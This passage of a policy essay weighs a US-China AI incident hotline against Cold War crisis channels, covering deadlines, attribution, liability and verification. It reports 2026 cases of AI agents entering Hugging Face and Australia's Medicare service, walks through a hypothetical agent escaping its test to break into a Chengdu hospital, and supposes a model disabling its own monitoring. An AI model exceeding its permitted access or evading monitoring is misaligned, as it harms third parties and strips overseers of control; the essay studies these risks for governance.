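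Kyle Chan, a fellow at Brookings, suggests starting with limited exchanges of non-sensitive technical information, though he warns that distrust could hinder even that. Such exchanges would give the two staffs a reason to use the link before an emergency. Brookings also held a discussion in October on practical steps for the dialogue, according to China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026).

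| Design | Nearest Cold War model | What both sides must agree on |
|---|---|---|
| Horowitz and Scharre: rules for autonomous military systems | INCSEA | Acceptable behaviour when the systems meet |
| Ruhl: a dedicated hotline | The 1963 link | Equipment and contacts |
| Sun: contacts, classes of incident, emergency procedures | Risk reduction centres | Categories of events |
| Yuyuan Tantian: duties, deadlines and consequences | No close model | A definition of major risk, and how to treat a failure to report |
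| Chan: limited technical exchanges | Routine notices | Which information is harmless |

Penalties for not reporting would probably be the hardest part of the Chinese list. The hotline, INCSEA and the risk reduction centres all worked without them. A government that expects punishment for a late notice has a reason to deny that it knew about the incident.

### A hypothetical case: an agent in a hospital network

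Suppose an American company is testing an agent, an AI system that carries out long tasks by itself, on a simulated network. A configuration error leaves the agent connected to the internet. It breaks into a Chengdu hospital's appointment system, copies some files and slows the system down. Something similar happened in July 2026, when 700 OpenAI agents hacked the AI platform Hugging Face.

| Time after entry | Step | Cold War part it borrows |
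|---|---|---|
| 20 hours | The company notices unexpected traffic, stops the agent and saves its logs | None |
| 26 hours | The company tells the US government | None |
| 32 hours | An American duty officer sends a notice to Beijing | Fixed formats, from the risk reduction centres |
| 32 hours and 10 minutes | A Chinese duty officer acknowledges it | The operators' service line, also from the centres |
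| 33 to 55 hours | Chinese specialists compare the notice with the hospital's records | Checking a launch notice against satellite data |
| 56 hours | Beijing replies in Chinese, with questions | The hotline's rule that each side writes in its own language |
| Some months later | Specialists from both countries review the case | INCSEA's yearly meetings |

In the notice, the American officer would give the hospital's network address, the times the agent entered and stopped, and the addresses it operated from. The officer would add that the company had shut the agent down and kept the files it took. The notice would not need to name the model or describe how the agent got in.

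The company may be slow to make the first call, because an engineer may at first see only an odd log entry, and lawyers may want to know more before anyone outside the company is told. American officials also have to make sure that the intrusion was not a secret operation by one of their own agencies. The duty officer may not be cleared to know about such operations, and describing one as an accident could damage the channel's reputation.

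China's specialists can check much of the notice. If hospital records show traffic from the stated addresses that ended when the notice says it did, the American account becomes more plausible. The records cannot show why the agent was sent. Moscow could likewise check only part of President Johnson's message about the USS *Liberty*, because it could watch where the American aircraft flew but could not read the pilots' orders.

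Beijing's acknowledgement should confirm only that it has received the notice, as in Ruhl's text-only design. In its substantive reply, Beijing might ask which files the agent copied and whether it had entered other hospitals. It might also demand an apology, as it did after the 2001 aircraft collision. The negotiators could reduce that difficulty by stating in advance that a notice is not an admission of legal liability. A dispute over liability helped to stop the joint warning centre in Moscow. A liability dispute over this incident would be much more serious if a patient had died while the appointment system was down.

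In the later review, the two teams could discuss how the agent escaped from its test and why the warning took 32 hours. The AI specialists would share a profession, as the naval officers at the INCSEA reviews did, but many of those needed work for companies, which would have to let them attend.

### Where the Medicare warning was delayed

A real case from 2026 suggests that 32 hours is optimistic. In June, during an internal training and evaluation exercise, an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of Australia's Medicare Statistics Reporting Service. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the model reached individual patients' records, according to EconoTimes. The Australian government did not hear about the breach until September (*Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*, Information Age, November 2026). The prime minister considered the direct effects minor but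 called the incident "completely unacceptable".

Australia is a close American ally, and the two governments can reach each other at any hour, so a hotline between them would not have shortened the delay. The delay arose before any government could have used a channel. Part of it may have been the time OpenAI took to notice or understand what its model had done, and part may have been the time it took to tell the Australian government.

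Such a delay does more harm if the victim finds the intrusion before the warning arrives. Suppose the hospital in Chengdu has a 10% chance each day of discovering the agent's traffic on its own. A warning sent after one day has a 90% chance of arriving before the discovery. After 15 days the chance is about 21%, and after 90 days about 1 in 13,000. A warning that arrives after the discovery can still help investigators, but it will look like an excuse.

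National rules make the problem worse because they set different deadlines for reporting. Chinese rules in force since November 2025 give operators of critical infrastructure one hour to report a fairly serious network incident, and most other operators four hours. California's frontier AI law of 2025 gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. Under that law, loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or injury, so the hospital case might not qualify.

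Beijing could therefore learn of an intrusion on the day the hospital found it and ask Washington for an explanation before any American official had heard of it. If Washington truthfully replied that it knew nothing, it would sound as if it were lying. The most useful American step would be to require companies to tell a named government office within a day or so when their systems enter someone else's network. The United States could do this without China's agreement. California may move sooner than Washington on related questions, as state senator Jerry McNerney told Yuyuan Tantian, but a state cannot run a channel to Beijing.

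### Limits of the Cold War comparison

The largest difference from the Cold War measures is the role of private companies. Those measures covered missiles and warships that governments owned, so when Washington sent a message about an American ship, it was reporting on something it commanded. With AI, the people who know what happened usually work for a company. Lim and Kok say the proposed system is missing the private sector. Requiring companies to report incidents to the government would fill part of this gap in the United States. China's government has more direct power over its companies, but managers there may also hide accidents if they fear punishment.

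Attribution is also less certain than for a missile, which rises from a known place. An AI agent might use an American model, run on a server in Singapore and follow the orders of a criminal in a third country. In Bessent's account, each government would report incidents involving its own models, which leaves open whether the United States would have to report this one. A rule requiring whoever learns of an intrusion to send the notice, without accepting blame, would avoid most of that argument, much as INCSEA's rules did at sea.

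Some of the most worrying incidents would leave nothing for the other side to observe. If a model in a California laboratory disabled its own monitoring but stayed on the laboratory's computers, Chinese officials would have no records to compare with an American notice. They could not tell whether the notice was complete or whether Washington had failed to report similar cases. American officials would have the same doubts about a laboratory in Hangzhou. The launch notices of 1988 avoided this problem because satellites could detect every launch. The channel is therefore likely to work best for incidents that cross the border, at least at first. Abiri argues that the governments should next discuss what developers must do before releasing a system, which would address some of the dangers that the channel cannot.

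Open-weight models raise a different difficulty, because anyone can download one and run it privately, where its developer cannot see what it does or switch it off. Many of the leading Chinese models are open-weight, while the leading American companies mostly keep theirs on their own servers. Even if both governments were honest, Washington would probably have more incidents to report and might suspect Beijing of hiding its own. Beijing could fairly answer that it had no way of knowing about them. It could still warn Washington when a dangerous flaw was discovered in a model after release, and American officials could tell Beijing when they found a Chinese model involved in an attack.

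A notice can also reveal weaknesses, as a Soviet report of the 1983 false alarm would have done. An American notice about the hospital would disclose that a company's safeguards had failed, and competitors in China would want to know how. It would also confirm that the hospital was easy to enter, though Beijing would benefit from learning that. Fixed formats can leave out the method and the model's name, which is the kind of limited exchange Chan has in mind. They offer less protection if the number of notices is itself embarrassing.

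The most obvious objection is that a government could use the channel to lie. An intelligence agency caught inside a hospital network might say that an AI agent had entered by mistake. Suppose Chinese officials think that 90 of every 100 intrusions by American AI systems are accidental and 10 are deliberate. The table shows how much a warning should change their minds under three assumptions about how Washington behaves.

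| Washington's behaviour | Accidents it warns about | Deliberate intrusions it warns about | Chance of intent after a warning | Chance of intent after silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly honest and prompt | 80% | 10% | 1.4% | 33% |
| Honest, but companies rarely report in time | 20% | 10% | 5.3% | 11% |
| Uses warnings equally often as cover | 80% | 80% | 10% | 10% |

With these invented figures, the channel is informative if it is prompt and mostly honest, but worthless if it is used as cover. Delays by companies reduce its value nearly as much as dishonesty by officials.

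However, spies who give a false warning while their intrusion is still secret will lose their access, because the hospital will close the hole they used. An early warning is therefore more believable than one that arrives after the victim has complained, which is another reason to set short deadlines. Early timing would not help Chinese officials detect a false warning from spies who had already taken everything they wanted.

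Another limit is that the United States and China lack the fear that gave Soviet and American leaders a reason to answer each other. The AI accidents of 2026 have been embarrassing and sometimes costly, but none has brought the two countries close to war, so Beijing may feel free to ignore a warning when it is angry about something else. But Beijing's seatbelt objection to military channels hardly applies to this one. Answering a notice about the Chengdu hospital would mainly help Chinese patients, and refusing it would leave an intruder's tools in a Chinese network.

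### A channel alongside the race

Manoj Harjani, who studies AI governance at the S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies in Singapore, thinks a notification system is well within the two countries' reach as a confidence-building measure, but he doubts it will reduce competition between them. He told Lim and Kok that companies on both sides will keep pressing for an advantage and that "little will change" in that respect.

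Events since September support him. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the United States announced further limits on Chinese access to advanced AI chips. BigGo Finance reported that on the day of the meeting Trump said he opposed strong regulation meant to control or suppress the technology. George Chen of The Asia Group, an American advisory firm, told Lim and Kok that China regards Washington's "zero sum" approach as the main problem. In the month of the New York talks, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published an essay that called for a safety slowdown and also described a Chinese lead in AI as a grave danger to the United States and the world.

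Harjani's point is a reason not to expect too much of the channel, but it is not a strong reason against building it. The hotline and the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement were meant to stop particular events from being misread. The hotline did not slow the nuclear arms race, and American and Soviet warships kept following each other after the agreement. Competition may even increase the need for such a measure in AI, because companies in a hurry test their systems less thoroughly and rivals are quicker to suspect an attack.

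A more serious worry is that leaders might treat the channel as a substitute for preventing accidents. Trump can point to it as a guardrail while opposing stronger ones, and Beijing can point to it while its companies release models that nobody can withdraw. Soviet delegates once made a similar complaint about small measures that distracted from disarmament. The objection would be persuasive if the channel diverted money or political effort from making systems safer, but that is unlikely because it needs only a few dozen staff and a secure line. It would do more harm if officials announced it but didn't staff it, because each government might wait for a warning that nobody on the other side was assigned to send.
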